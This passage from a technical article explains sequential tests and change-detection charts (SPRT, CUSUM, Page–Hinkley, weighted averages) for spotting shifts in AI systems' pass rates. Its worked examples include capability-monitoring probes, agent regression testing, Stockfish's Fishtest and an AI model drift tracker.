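The operator can reach a decision in fewer attempts, on average, by using a separate log-likelihood ratio for each task. A pass on a task that the system normally passes 2% of the time is much stronger evidence of a rise in capability than a pass on an easy task. If such a rise multiplies every task's odds of passing by about 2.7, the average pass rate rises to 30%. With tasks still drawn at random, the average information per attempt under H₁ is 0.050 instead of 0.028, and the expected number of attempts falls from 84 to about 47. This method requires good estimates of 50 baseline pass rates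 and a reasonable guess about how each one would rise. A wrong guess mainly slows detection, but wrong baseline rates can also cause false alarms.

Random task order does not remove effects that a whole run shares. If faster servers raise the average pass rate from 20% to 23% for a day, a test that starts and finishes that day has about a 23% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Setting α and β to 0.001 lowers that chance only to about 8%, far above the intended 0.1%. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the inequalities behind the boundaries still hold for dependent observations, but only if the operator accounts for the dependence when computing the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence. The formulas for the expected number of attempts no longer hold.

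### The test in use

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether a change to a software agent's prompt, tools or model has made it worse. H₀ is a pass rate at or above some acceptable level, and H₁ is a rate lower by a chosen amount, so failures push the sum towards an alarm. An operator looking for new capabilities would reverse the direction of the test.

AgentAssay adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. When the number of attempts is fixed in advance, the agent passes if the whole Wilson confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. For example, if the required level is 85%, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts passes after 200 attempts but not after 50 or 100. The sequential version uses the same three verdicts, and the verdict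 is inconclusive while the sum is still between its boundaries.

Bhardwaj compared the sequential test with a fixed 100 attempts, using four models on e-commerce, customer-support and coding tasks. The sequential test used 22 attempts every time and cut the average cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064.

The 78% saving is close to the largest the test could have produced, because every agent passed every attempt. Each pass moves the sum by the same amount, so the sum always crosses the boundary at the same attempt when there are no failures. The agents' pass rates never fell, so the experiment measured how many attempts the test needs to give an all-clear but not whether it detects a regression. For an agent with a required pass rate of 90% and a possible drop to 80%, Bhardwaj's formula gives about 54 attempts on average whether or not the drop has occurred. (The paper's worked example gives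 34 attempts for the agent that has dropped, which doesn't match the formula.) A saving of about half is therefore more realistic than 78% when agents sometimes fail.

AgentAssay also compares "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features such as the number of tokens and steps an agent uses. The fingerprints detected differences in 86% of comparisons in which the pass rate had not changed. Bhardwaj counts this as detection power, but the experiment introduced no known faults, so it is unclear whether the differences mattered.

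The chess engine Stockfish is a much larger and longer-running example. Volunteers run its testing program, Fishtest, on their own computers, where a proposed version plays thousands of games against the current one. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalised form of Wald's test, which replaces unknown quantities in the hypotheses with estimates from the games. A forum post, *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, explains the basic procedure, in which α and β are both 0.05 and the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. The developers discard a change if it reaches the lower boundary. If it reaches the upper one, they test it again, giving the engines more time to choose moves.

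Fishtest states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, a measure of playing strength scaled by the noise in the results. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) lists a change, accepted on 28 February, that passed its first test after 89,472 games. The hypotheses were no gain and a gain of 2 units. The results imply a gain of about 3 units, above the upper hypothesis, which helps explain the quick decision. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) lists a code simplification that needed 517,472 games. Its hypotheses were a loss of 1.75 units and a gain of 0.25, also 2 units apart. The new version won 133,271 games and lost 133,575, which implies a loss of about 0.4 units. A test is more likely to run this long when the true difference lies between the two hypotheses, although luck also affects the length.

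Fishtest's test items also differ in difficulty, because some chess openings favour one side. Two games from the same opening with the colours reversed are therefore not independent, so Fishtest analyses games in pairs with five possible combined results, from two losses to two wins. In the first test of the 28 February change, the estimated variance is about half what it would be if the games were treated as independent, so detecting the same difference in strength takes about half as many games. Giving each probe task its own pass rate brings a similar gain.

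Both examples compare fixed versions, and chess games cost far less to run than most agent tasks. Other sequential methods for AI evaluation often have a different aim. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses group sequential testing, which checks the results after each batch and applies a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated checks. On results from 206 vision-language models, stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The framework can also stop once a score is clearly above or below a chosen value, which is closer to what an alarm needs.

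The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), developed at the UK AI Security Institute, also stops when an estimate is precise enough. It removed 57% to 97% of 2,000 planned attempts in nine test settings and changed the score by at most 2.2 points. When the estimated pass rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop, because a rare success can follow a long series of failures. This precaution matters for dangerous capabilities. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) cautions that the savings from sequential methods depend on difficulty.

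### Why the test cannot wait for a change

An operator could run a new sequential test on every version, but with α = 0.05, false alarms would be as frequent as with an ordinary 5% significance test on every version. Lowering α to 0.001 raises the expected number of attempts only from 78 to 89 when nothing has changed, but from 84 to 209 when the version's success rate has risen to 30%. Each test also starts from zero, ignoring earlier results even if several versions have produced slightly high scores.

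Bhardwaj suggests saving attempts by starting each test with evidence from the previous version. The error guarantee then holds only if the two versions' pass rates differ by no more than half the change the test is designed to detect. An operator can't assume this without already knowing that no large change has occurred.

Running one continuous test across all versions fails for a different reason. If the pass rate is still 20%, the test will most likely reach the lower boundary within a few daily runs and end with the decision that nothing has changed. It would then miss a rise in the second month.

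Removing the lower boundary keeps the test running, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is still at most 1/18. But while the pass rate stays unchanged, the sum falls by an average of 1.29 per run, reaching about −39 after 30 days. If the pass rate then rises to 30%, the sum climbs by an average of 1.41 per run and needs about 29 more days to reach 2.89. A sum that started at zero on the day of the change would need only two or three. The detection delay therefore grows with the time before the change. CUSUM, the next method, prevents this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative.

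## CUSUM: adding up small departures until they count

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published the CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule in 1954 as a method of industrial inspection. Each run needs only one addition, and the operator stores only one number between runs.

### A ratio test that keeps restarting

Page proposed repeating Wald's test until the result indicates a change. Whenever the sum reaches the lower boundary, which indicates no change, the operator resets it to zero and starts a new test with the next run. Monitoring ends only when the sum reaches the upper boundary.

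This makes the position of the lower boundary important. If it stayed at −2.25, the sum could be near −2 when the pass rate rises, and the first run or two after the change would only bring it back to zero. Page therefore put the lower boundary at zero, so that evidence for no change never builds up. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with S_0 = 0,

where ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio of run t. The operator raises an alarm at the first run where S_t exceeds the alarm threshold b. In the running example, a run with x passes has ℓ_t = 0.539x − 6.68, so 13 or more passes raise S and 12 or fewer lower it.

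The same rule works when the operator doesn't know which day to start adding from. Each day, the operator could add up the log-likelihood ratios from every possible starting day to the present and keep the largest total. Page's rule gets the same result by adding the latest run's ratio to yesterday's largest total and resetting to zero if the sum is negative. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as inserting the most likely change point into the likelihood ratio at each step. It also writes S_t as the running sum without resets, minus its lowest value so far. This difference stays small until the change and then grows.

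### The rule on a short series

In the invented series below, the system's pass rate is 20% for the first eight daily runs and 30% from run 9. With an alarm threshold of 5.9, the mean time to false alarm is at least e^5.9, or about 365 runs, if the operator's model of the scores is correct. The last column shows a weighted average for later comparison.

| Run | Passes | Log-likelihood ratio | S | Weighted average |
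|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 7 | −2.9 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 15 | +1.4 | 1.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 8 | −2.4 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 10 | −1.3 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 9 | −1.8 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 14 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 16 | +1.9 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| 11 | 12 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| 12 | 15 | +1.4 | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| 13 | 13 | +0.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
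| 14 | 17 | +2.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

The 15 passes on run 4 raise S, but two ordinary scores bring it back to zero. After run 8, S climbs on every run except one and passes the threshold on run 14, a detection delay of six runs. Without the resets, the sum would have been −9.8 after run 8 and still −2.9 after run 14.

Dividing everything by 0.539 turns the rule into a count of passes. After each run, the operator adds the number of passes minus 12.4 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if it exceeds 10.9. Runs 9 to 14 contain 87 passes, 12.7 more than six runs at 12.4.

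### Estimating when the change began

An alarm on run 14 doesn't mean that the system changed on run 14, and an operator looking for the update responsible needs an earlier date. If L_k is the plain sum after run k, then the estimate of the last run before the change is

κ̂ = the k, from 0 to t − 1, at which L_k is lowest,

as *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives from the likelihood. The operator doesn't need to keep the plain sum to use this formula, because it reaches a new minimum whenever S returns to zero. The estimated start is simply the run after S was last zero. In the series above that is run 9, which is correct.

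The estimated start is often less accurate. If run 8 had produced 13 passes instead of 9, S would have been 0.3 after that run and the estimate would have been run 8. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* includes a worked example with a much larger error, but doesn't comment on it. The example has seven random observations with a mean of 50, followed by eight with a mean of about 56.5. The CUSUM signals on observation 12 but was last at zero on observation 1, so the estimated start is observation 2, six observations too early.

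The chapter also estimates the new mean, in effect by averaging the observations since the last zero. The result is 55.2, which is too low because the average includes six observations from before the change. In the probe series, the same method gives 14.5 passes per run. An operator should treat both estimates as rough guides and examine updates on either side of the estimated date.

### The form for normally distributed scores

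Industrial charts usually assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If μ_0 is the baseline mean, σ the standard deviation of a run's score, and Δ the rise to detect, the log-likelihood ratio given by Granjon (2014), in *The CUSUM algorithm*, is

ℓ_t = (Δ/σ²) × (x_t − μ_0 − Δ/2)

A score counts as evidence of a rise only if it is more than halfway from the old mean to the new one. Textbooks usually express this in standard deviations. With y_t = (x_t − μ_0)/σ, the rule becomes

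C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + y_t − k), with an alarm when C_t > h

The constant k, called the *allowance*, is half the rise to be detected, measured in standard deviations. The operator subtracts it from every score so that ordinary variation around the baseline doesn't accumulate. The threshold h equals bσ/Δ, where b is the threshold on the log-likelihood scale.

For a rise from 10 passes to 15, the normal form counts passes in excess of 12.5 per run, close to the exact value of 12.4. The total needed for an alarm depends on the noise. With 50 equally hard tasks, the variance is 8 and the alarm comes at 5.9 × 8/5, or about 9.4 excess passes. The exact threshold is higher, at 10.9, partly because scores vary more as the pass rate rises towards 50%. With the mixed probe set, the variance is only 4.7, so 5.5 excess passes are enough and the alarm would have come on run 12 instead of run 14. A shared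 run effect of 3 points raises the variance to about 7 and the threshold to 8.2 excess passes, which delays the alarm to run 14 again.

In practice the operator has to estimate the baseline mean and variance too. Granjon simulated a rise of one standard deviation after 1,000 observations, with a very high threshold of 100. The alarm came 201 observations after the change when the program was given the true baseline, and 278 after when it re-estimated the mean and variance from all the data so far. Both versions located the change to within one observation. This is a single simulated series, but it shows why estimating the baseline from data that include the change slows detection.

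### Choosing the size and direction of the change

CUSUM has to be set to detect a rise of a particular size. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice of size can substantially reduce the power to detect a change. In the running example, a lasting rise to 24% would mean an average score of 12 passes, which lowers S by 0.2 per run. An alarm would then depend on an unusually lucky stretch of scores.

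If the operator designs the rule for a rise to 25% instead, a run with x passes adds 0.288x − 3.23, and a system at 24% raises S by about 0.2 per run. But a system at 30% then adds an average of 1.09 per run instead of 1.41, so S takes longer to reach the same threshold.

Granjon recommends designing the rule for the most likely size of change or, if several sizes are plausible, the smallest. For dangerous capabilities, the smallest rise that matters is usually the better choice, since the operator has little basis for guessing the most likely one. Very large rises are easy to detect whichever size the rule is designed for. With the rule designed for 30%, a single run of 24 passes raises an alarm even when S starts at zero.

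In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed a way to detect rises of any size above a minimum. The operator runs Page's rule for the minimum rise and records when the sum returns to zero. After each new run, the operator also finds the largest log-likelihood ratio across every run since the last zero at which the rise could have started and every rise at least as large as the minimum. This avoids committing to one size of rise, but it takes more computation and needs its own threshold.

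The rules so far are one-sided, since they react only to rises. A two-sided CUSUM adds a second sum for falls:

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_{t−1} − y_t − k)

In the exact version for a fall from 20% to 10%, a run with x passes adds 5.89 − 0.81x to the second sum, so only scores of 7 or lower raise it. In the invented series, run 3 raises it to 0.2 and run 4 returns it to zero. The second sum produces false alarms of its own. An operator interested in new capabilities may not want a full assessment after every fall, but a lasting fall can reveal a broken test environment. A separate threshold and a less extensive response therefore make sense.

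After a false alarm, the operator usually restarts the sum at zero. If the operator is not sure the alarm was false, starting at half the threshold makes the rule more sensitive for the first few runs. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, in a two-sided normal CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, this "head start" shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the mean time to false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. In the running example, a head start of 2.95 would typically disappear within about three ordinary runs.

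### Single-score limits and weighted averages

The oldest control chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart, compares each new score with a fixed limit. The daily rule with a threshold of 16 or 20 passes is a Shewhart chart. In the running example, the limit has to be 19 passes to keep false alarms to about one in 400 runs, similar to the CUSUM's guarantee. This chart gives no alarm because the highest score in the series is 17. A limit of 16 would have signalled on run 10, four runs before the CUSUM, but it gives a false alarm about once a month.

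According to Xie and colleagues, a Shewhart chart gives the best chance, for a given rate of false alarms, of detecting a change from the first observation after it. CUSUM also uses earlier scores, which helps most when the change is small.

An exponentially weighted moving average also uses earlier scores, but gives older ones less and less weight:

A_t = w × x_t + (1 − w) × A_{t−1}, with A_0 = μ_0

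With w = 0.2, the latest score gets a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. After the first few runs, the standard deviation of A_t is σ√(w/(2 − w)), which here is a third of a single score's standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* places the limit 2.938 of these standard deviations from the baseline, so the upper limit in the running example is about 12.8 passes. The weighted average is 12.6 after run 13 and 13.5 after run 14, so it raises an alarm on run 14, as the CUSUM does.

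One series can't establish which chart is faster. In the chapter's own example, the weighted average signals two observations before the CUSUM, while its calculated averages for two-sided charts on normal data show almost no difference:

| Shift in the mean | Single-score limit | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 | 40 |
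| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The figures are average numbers of observations before an alarm. A rise from 10 passes to 15 is 1.8 standard deviations if the tasks are equally hard, so the CUSUM has a moderate advantage in the running example. Its advantage would be much larger for a rise to 12 or 13. The single-score limit detects very large jumps slightly faster, and according to the chapter, factories often use it alongside a CUSUM. That combination suits a learning system, which may improve gradually through weight updates and then jump when it stores a useful solution method.

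### The Page–Hinkley test in a working tracker

The website AI Stupid Level reruns fixed tests on commercial models to find out whether a provider has made a model worse without changing its name. It uses the Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM that compares each score with the average of past scores instead of a known baseline. According to its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, the site covered 25 models on 8 November 2026, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The site measures these models from outside, and a provider may replace or reconfigure them, so the results don't show how the test performs on a system that learns continuously.

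The site tests coding every four hours, with seven tasks and seven attempts at each. It tests reasoning and the use of software tools once a day. Each of these three suites has its own detector, which receives one score per day. For coding, that is the median of the day's runs. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives the rule and its constants. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1,

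m_t = m_{t−1} + (x̄_t − x_t − δ), with an alarm when m_t − min(m) > λ

Here x̄_t is the mean of all daily scores since the last reset, and min(m) is the lowest value of m so far. The tolerance δ, which serves the same purpose as the allowance in a CUSUM, is 0.01, or one point on a 100-point scale. The threshold λ is 0.30 for coding and reasoning. For tool use it is 0.50, and the statistic must stay above it for three daily runs in a row. Each detector needs ten daily scores before it can raise an alarm, and an alarm resets it completely so that it can estimate the new level.

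The constants largely determine how quickly the detector responds to a fall in scores. A lasting fall of 5 points adds about 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 per day, so m takes about eight days to rise by more than 0.30. A fall of 2 points adds only 0.01 per day at first, and less as the running mean also falls, so the detector will probably miss it.

AI Stupid Level checked this by inserting falls of known size into simulated series, 400 times for each combination of fall and noise. The percentages are the shares detected within 30 days, followed by the median delay:

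| Day-to-day standard deviation | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | One in about 180 days |

The delays get shorter as the noise increases because random variation pushes the statistic over the threshold sooner. Some of those alarms would have happened even if nothing had changed, since at one false alarm in 180 days, about 15% of 30-day periods contain one.

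Noise is also why the tool-use rule is stricter. The median model's daily scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points on tool use, compared with 2.0 on reasoning. The ordinary rule would have given about two false tool-use alarms a month across all the models, while the stricter one gives about one every three or four months in simulation. But the stricter rule detects a 3-point fall within 30 days less than half the time.

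The evidence from real scores is weaker. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026), which describes a different set-up with ten coding tasks, reports seven alarms in 1,332 model-days, or about one per 190 model-days, that no known change in the served model could explain. Some of these may have been real declines. The record contained no confirmed decline, so we can't tell from it how many the detector would miss. The same is true of the site's status on 8 November, when all 75 detectors had enough data and none had raised an alarm.

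The *Public Benchmark Methodology* also gives a reason for using one score per day. In 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models, the standard deviation was 2.8 points within a day and 8.4 points between daily medians. If all the variation came from independent attempts, medians would vary less than single scores. Treating every hourly score as independent would therefore greatly overstate the evidence for a change. AI Stupid Level cautions that changes in the tasks and missing data may have contributed to the difference, so the difference doesn't isolate the run effects discussed earlier.

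Some of the site's past alarms came from its own methods. Until September 2026, one detector combined the three suites, although their scores are on different scales. It produced 1,145 change points and 46 supposed provider-wide incidents. The suites now have separate detectors, and the site identifies each version of a test by a fingerprint of its prompts, tests and checks. When the fingerprint changes, the detector restarts so that a harder task isn't mistaken for a weaker model, but it then can't raise an alarm for another ten days.

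To detect sudden collapses, the site runs an hourly check called the canary, which uses two fixed tasks with two attempts at each. It compares the averages of the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous seven days, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two periods to have different amounts of noise. An alarm requires a fall of at least 12 points and a p-value below 0.01. An earlier version flagged any 10% fall in the 24-hour average without a significance test, and AI Stupid Level has retracted all 446 incidents that version reported.

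In a replay of past data, the site inserted 22 drops from a perfect score of 100 to 50. The canary detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours. Drops that large are easy to detect, so the replay doesn't show whether the canary would detect drops of 15 or 20 points.

### Reversing the test to detect gains

The tracker's Page–Hinkley test responds only to falls, which are what its users care about. To detect gains, the operator swaps the score and the running mean:

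m_t = m_{t−1} + (x_t − x̄_t − δ)

The alarm rule stays the same. Feeding 1 − x_t into the original detector has the same effect and requires no change to its code.

On the invented series, with scores as fractions of 50 and the tracker's constants for coding, m − min(m) is 0.23 after run 13 and 0.32 after run 14. The reversed test therefore raises its alarm on the same run as the CUSUM, without using the known baseline of 10 passes. By then the running mean has risen from 10.1 passes to 12, which suggests that this method could miss slow growth because the mean would rise along with the scores.

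An operator should test the constants before copying them. The score from one run of 50 equally hard tasks has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, more than the noisiest case in the site's simulation, so false alarms would probably come more often than once in 180 runs. The mixed probe set, at 4.3 points, lies between the site's two noisier cases.

To detect sudden gains, the canary needs the opposite sign in its CUSUM and tasks that the system almost always fails. If the system passes 2% of attempts, four or more passes in the 24 attempts made over six hours would occur by chance in only about one six-hour period in 800.

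## Detection delay against false alarms

The alarm threshold of 5.9 in the CUSUM example is a compromise between fast detection and few false alarms. A threshold of 2.5 would have raised the alarm on run 10 of the invented series instead of run 14, but it guarantees an average of only 12 runs before a false alarm. Statisticians have worked out the best possible compromise, which requires exact definitions of the false-alarm rate and the delay.

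### Counting false alarms when monitoring has no end

The error rate of a single significance test is not a useful measure for an unlimited series of tests. If independent daily tests each have a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the first false alarm takes 1,000 tests on average, but one is certain to occur eventually, as it is with CUSUM.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three ways to limit false alarms. The operator can set a minimum for the mean time to false alarm, limit the chance of a false alarm within a fixed number of runs, or limit that chance over the whole stream. The last limit is the strictest, because the rule must then have some chance of never raising an alarm. The one-sided sequential test meets this limit, but the later a change comes, the longer the test takes to detect it. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) uses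 the chance of a false alarm for series of limited length and the mean time to false alarm for unlimited ones. A three-month trial could therefore use the chance of a false alarm, but monitoring a system that keeps learning indefinitely requires the mean time.

A mean can hide a lot. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) warns that a rule can meet a required mean while concentrating its false alarms early in the series. A rule that raises an alarm on run 1 half the time, and otherwise on run 729, has a mean of 365 runs and would be useless. CUSUM does not behave like this. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, its time to false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high, so the mean determines everything else:

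chance of a false alarm within n runs ≈ 1 − e^(−n/mean)

When the mean time to a false alarm is 365 runs, the chance of a false alarm is 8% in the first 30 runs and 63% in the first 365. In *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), a study of heart-attack patients, a mean of 180 measurements implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60.

Repeating a test at the 5% level (α = 0.05) gives a false alarm after 20 runs on average if the tests are independent. If any form of dependence is allowed, *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that the average is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, which is 10.5 runs here.

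### Average and worst-case delay

The delay depends on the value of the CUSUM statistic S when the change occurs. If a few lucky scores have already raised S to 3, the alarm comes sooner than if S is at zero. A definition of delay therefore has to specify which value of S at the change it uses.

Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, uses the average delay given that no false alarm came first, E[τ − κ | τ > κ]. This average can vary with the change point κ, so the usual criterion takes its largest value over all κ. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used a harsher measure that also assumes the least favourable scores before the change. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, call this the "worst-worst-case" delay and consider it overly pessimistic. But *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012)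 points out that it gives an average delay that holds whatever the earlier scores were.

For CUSUM, both measures equal the average delay for a change that precedes the first run, because the least favourable history leaves S at zero, its starting value. Xie and colleagues note that this makes the delay easy to estimate. In the running example, the operator simulates many series with a 30% pass rate from the start and averages the number of runs to an alarm.

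Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that, for a given mean time to false alarm, no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. An operator could, for example, lower the threshold in the first month and raise it afterwards, keeping the same mean time to false alarm. Early changes would then be easier to catch and later ones harder. There is a milder trade-off of the same kind between CUSUM and the closely related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting runs, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. CUSUM is faster for relatively early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for relatively late ones.

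### What CUSUM is optimal for

Lorden compared all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ runs. He proved that for large γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

ln γ / I

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio of a run after the change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sequential probability ratio test. CUSUM with the threshold b = ln γ achieves this. The result is asymptotic: the ratio between CUSUM's delay and the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows, which leaves open how well CUSUM does at a mean of 365.

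Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that if the operator sets the threshold so that CUSUM's mean time to false alarm is exactly γ, no rule with a mean of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay by Lorden's measure. This holds whether γ is large or small.

Both results assume that the scores are independent, that the operator knows their exact distribution before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and lasting. A learning system can easily violate all of these assumptions. When they do hold, the theorems show that no other test on the same scores could do much better by Lorden's measure.

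If nothing has changed, a threshold of b gives an average of at least e^b runs before a false alarm. The proof divides the series into cycles, each starting with S at zero and ending when S either returns to zero or passes b. Without a change, a cycle ends in an alarm with probability at most e^(−b), by the same reasoning that gives Wald's boundaries. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^b cycles on average, and each cycle lasts at least one run.

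### The trade-off in numbers

After a rise from 20% to 30%, S climbs by an average of 1.41 per run, so it takes about 5.9/1.41 = 4.2 runs to reach the threshold of 5.9. The table gives delays estimated the same way for other thresholds and rises, and each column uses a CUSUM designed for that column's rise.

| Threshold | Guaranteed mean time to false alarm | Delay, rise to 25% | Delay, rise to 30% | Delay, rise to 35% |
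|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 30 runs | 9.2 runs | 2.4 runs | 1.1 runs |
| 5.9 | 365 runs | 16 runs | 4.2 runs | 1.9 runs |
| 8.2 | about 3,600 runs | 22 runs | 5.8 runs | 2.7 runs |
| 11.8 | about 133,000 runs | 32 runs | 8.4 runs | 3.9 runs |

Doubling the threshold from 5.9 to 11.8 doubles the delay but squares the guaranteed mean number of runs before a false alarm, from one year of daily runs to 365 years. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 1.6 runs to the delay when the score rises to 30%. An operator can therefore keep false alarms rare with little added delay, even when running many probes at once requires a higher threshold.

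Halving the rise from 10 points to 5 makes the detection delay almost four times as long. Small rises are detected faster when the starting rate is low, as is also true of the sequential probability ratio test. At a threshold of 5.9, a rise from 2% to 6% takes about 4.4 runs to detect, only slightly longer than the 10-point rise in the running example.

These are first-order estimates, which keep only the part of the delay that grows with the threshold. They leave out the *overshoot*, the amount by which S passes the threshold, which is substantial here because a single run can add 2 or 3 to S. They also omit the resets to zero, which shorten the delay a little. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper bound that allows for such effects by adding a term for the spread of the log-likelihood ratio. For a rise to 30%, the bound is about 6.6 runs. A closer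 approximation that includes the overshoot and the resets gives about 4.9.

The guaranteed time is much less accurate than the delay, because many cycles last longer than one run and overshoot makes false alarms rarer than the proof assumes. Correcting approximately for both effects gives a mean of roughly 1,800 runs for a threshold of 5.9. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) describes a threshold of ln γ as sufficient, but a lower one can also meet the target. An operator who wants a mean of 365 runs could lower the threshold to about 4.3, which would shorten the average delay from 4.9 runs to about 3.8. Simulating the rule on unchanged scores before using it is worthwhile.

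*Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) considers fixing the required delay first and then making false alarms as rare as possible. That order may suit dangerous capabilities better, since an operator may know how many days a new capability can safely go unnoticed. If that limit is three daily runs, the first-order threshold is 3 × 1.41, or 4.2, and the mean time to false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 68 runs. The operator then has to decide whether it can run a full assessment in response to a false alarm about every two months.

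### Larger runs, more frequent runs and total testing

Each attempt after a rise to 30% adds an average of 0.0282 to the sum, so reaching 5.9 takes about 210 attempts. To first order, this number doesn't depend on how many attempts the operator makes each day. The 210 attempts take 8.4 days at 25 a day, 4.2 days at 50 a day and 2.1 days at 100 a day. Testing more each day shortens the delay, but it also increases the testing done before the change, which for most probes will be nearly all of the testing.

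The guarantee is stated in runs, so an operator who moves to two runs a day needs it to cover 730 runs to last a year. That raises the threshold to 6.6 and the detection delay to about 234 attempts.

Shared run effects matter more. For roughly normal scores, the information in a run is Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the rise and σ is the standard deviation of the run's score. For the mixed probe set with a run effect of 3 points and one attempt per task, σ² is 27.8 squared points. A 10-point rise then gives information of 1.8 per run and takes about 3.3 runs, or 160 attempts, to detect. Making four attempts per task shortens the delay only to 1.6 runs and doubles the total to about 320 attempts. The information per run can't exceed 5.6 for this rise, however many attempts a run contains. More frequent runs avoid this limit only if their run effects are independent, which is unlikely for two runs an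 hour apart on the same slow server.

### When the size of the rise is unknown

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe CUSUM's dependence on exact distributions as a known drawback. Estimates of the delay show how much a wrong guess about the size of the rise slows detection.

Suppose the operator designs the rule for 30% and the pass rate rises only to 25%. S then climbs by just 0.06 per run on average, and the first-order formula gives a delay of 97 runs. This is far too long, because ordinary variation usually carries such a slowly climbing S over the threshold much sooner. The approximation that allows for overshoot and resets gives about 20 runs, compared with 16 for a rule designed for 25%. The opposite mistake adds less delay. If the operator designs for 25% and the rate rises to 30%, the delay is about 6 runs instead of 5. This is another reason to design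 for the smallest rise that matters.

One remedy is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different rise, and to act on the first alarm. With three, designed for rises to 25%, 30% and 40%, the threshold has to go up by ln 3, from 5.9 to 7.0, to guarantee the same mean of 365 runs to a false alarm. The first-order delay is then 19 runs for a rise to 25%, 5.0 for 30% and 1.3 for 40%. A single CUSUM designed for 25% takes 16, 5.4 and 2.3 runs for the same rises. The three CUSUMs use the same scores and tend to raise false alarms together, so a smaller increase in the threshold would be enough, but the gain in this example is still small. Parallel CUSUMs are more useful when the plausible rises cover a wider range or when each run is so small that even a large rise takes many runs to detect.

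The other main remedy is Lorden's search over every rise above a minimum, known as the generalized likelihood ratio test. Its delay approaches the best possible value, ln γ / I, for each of those rises, without the operator having to specify which one to expect. The search makes high values more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold must be higher. With a minimum rise to 25%, Lorden's formal bound would put it at about 9.2 instead of 5.9. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe that bound as usually overly pessimistic. The operator can find a lower threshold by simulation.

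The search takes more computation as the series gets longer. Wang and Xie discuss two ways to reduce this computation: searching only a window of recent data, or using an adaptive CUSUM, which estimates the new level as data arrive. The computation is a serious obstacle for fast data streams, but a daily probe produces only 365 scores a year, and searching all of them takes negligible computation compared with running the probe.

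### A simulation with a mammography model

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a study led from the US Food and Drug Administration, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested CUSUM on a model that had won a competition in detecting breast cancer on mammograms. The model stayed fixed while the images changed, so the experiment covers detection of a shift in scores but not learning by the model.

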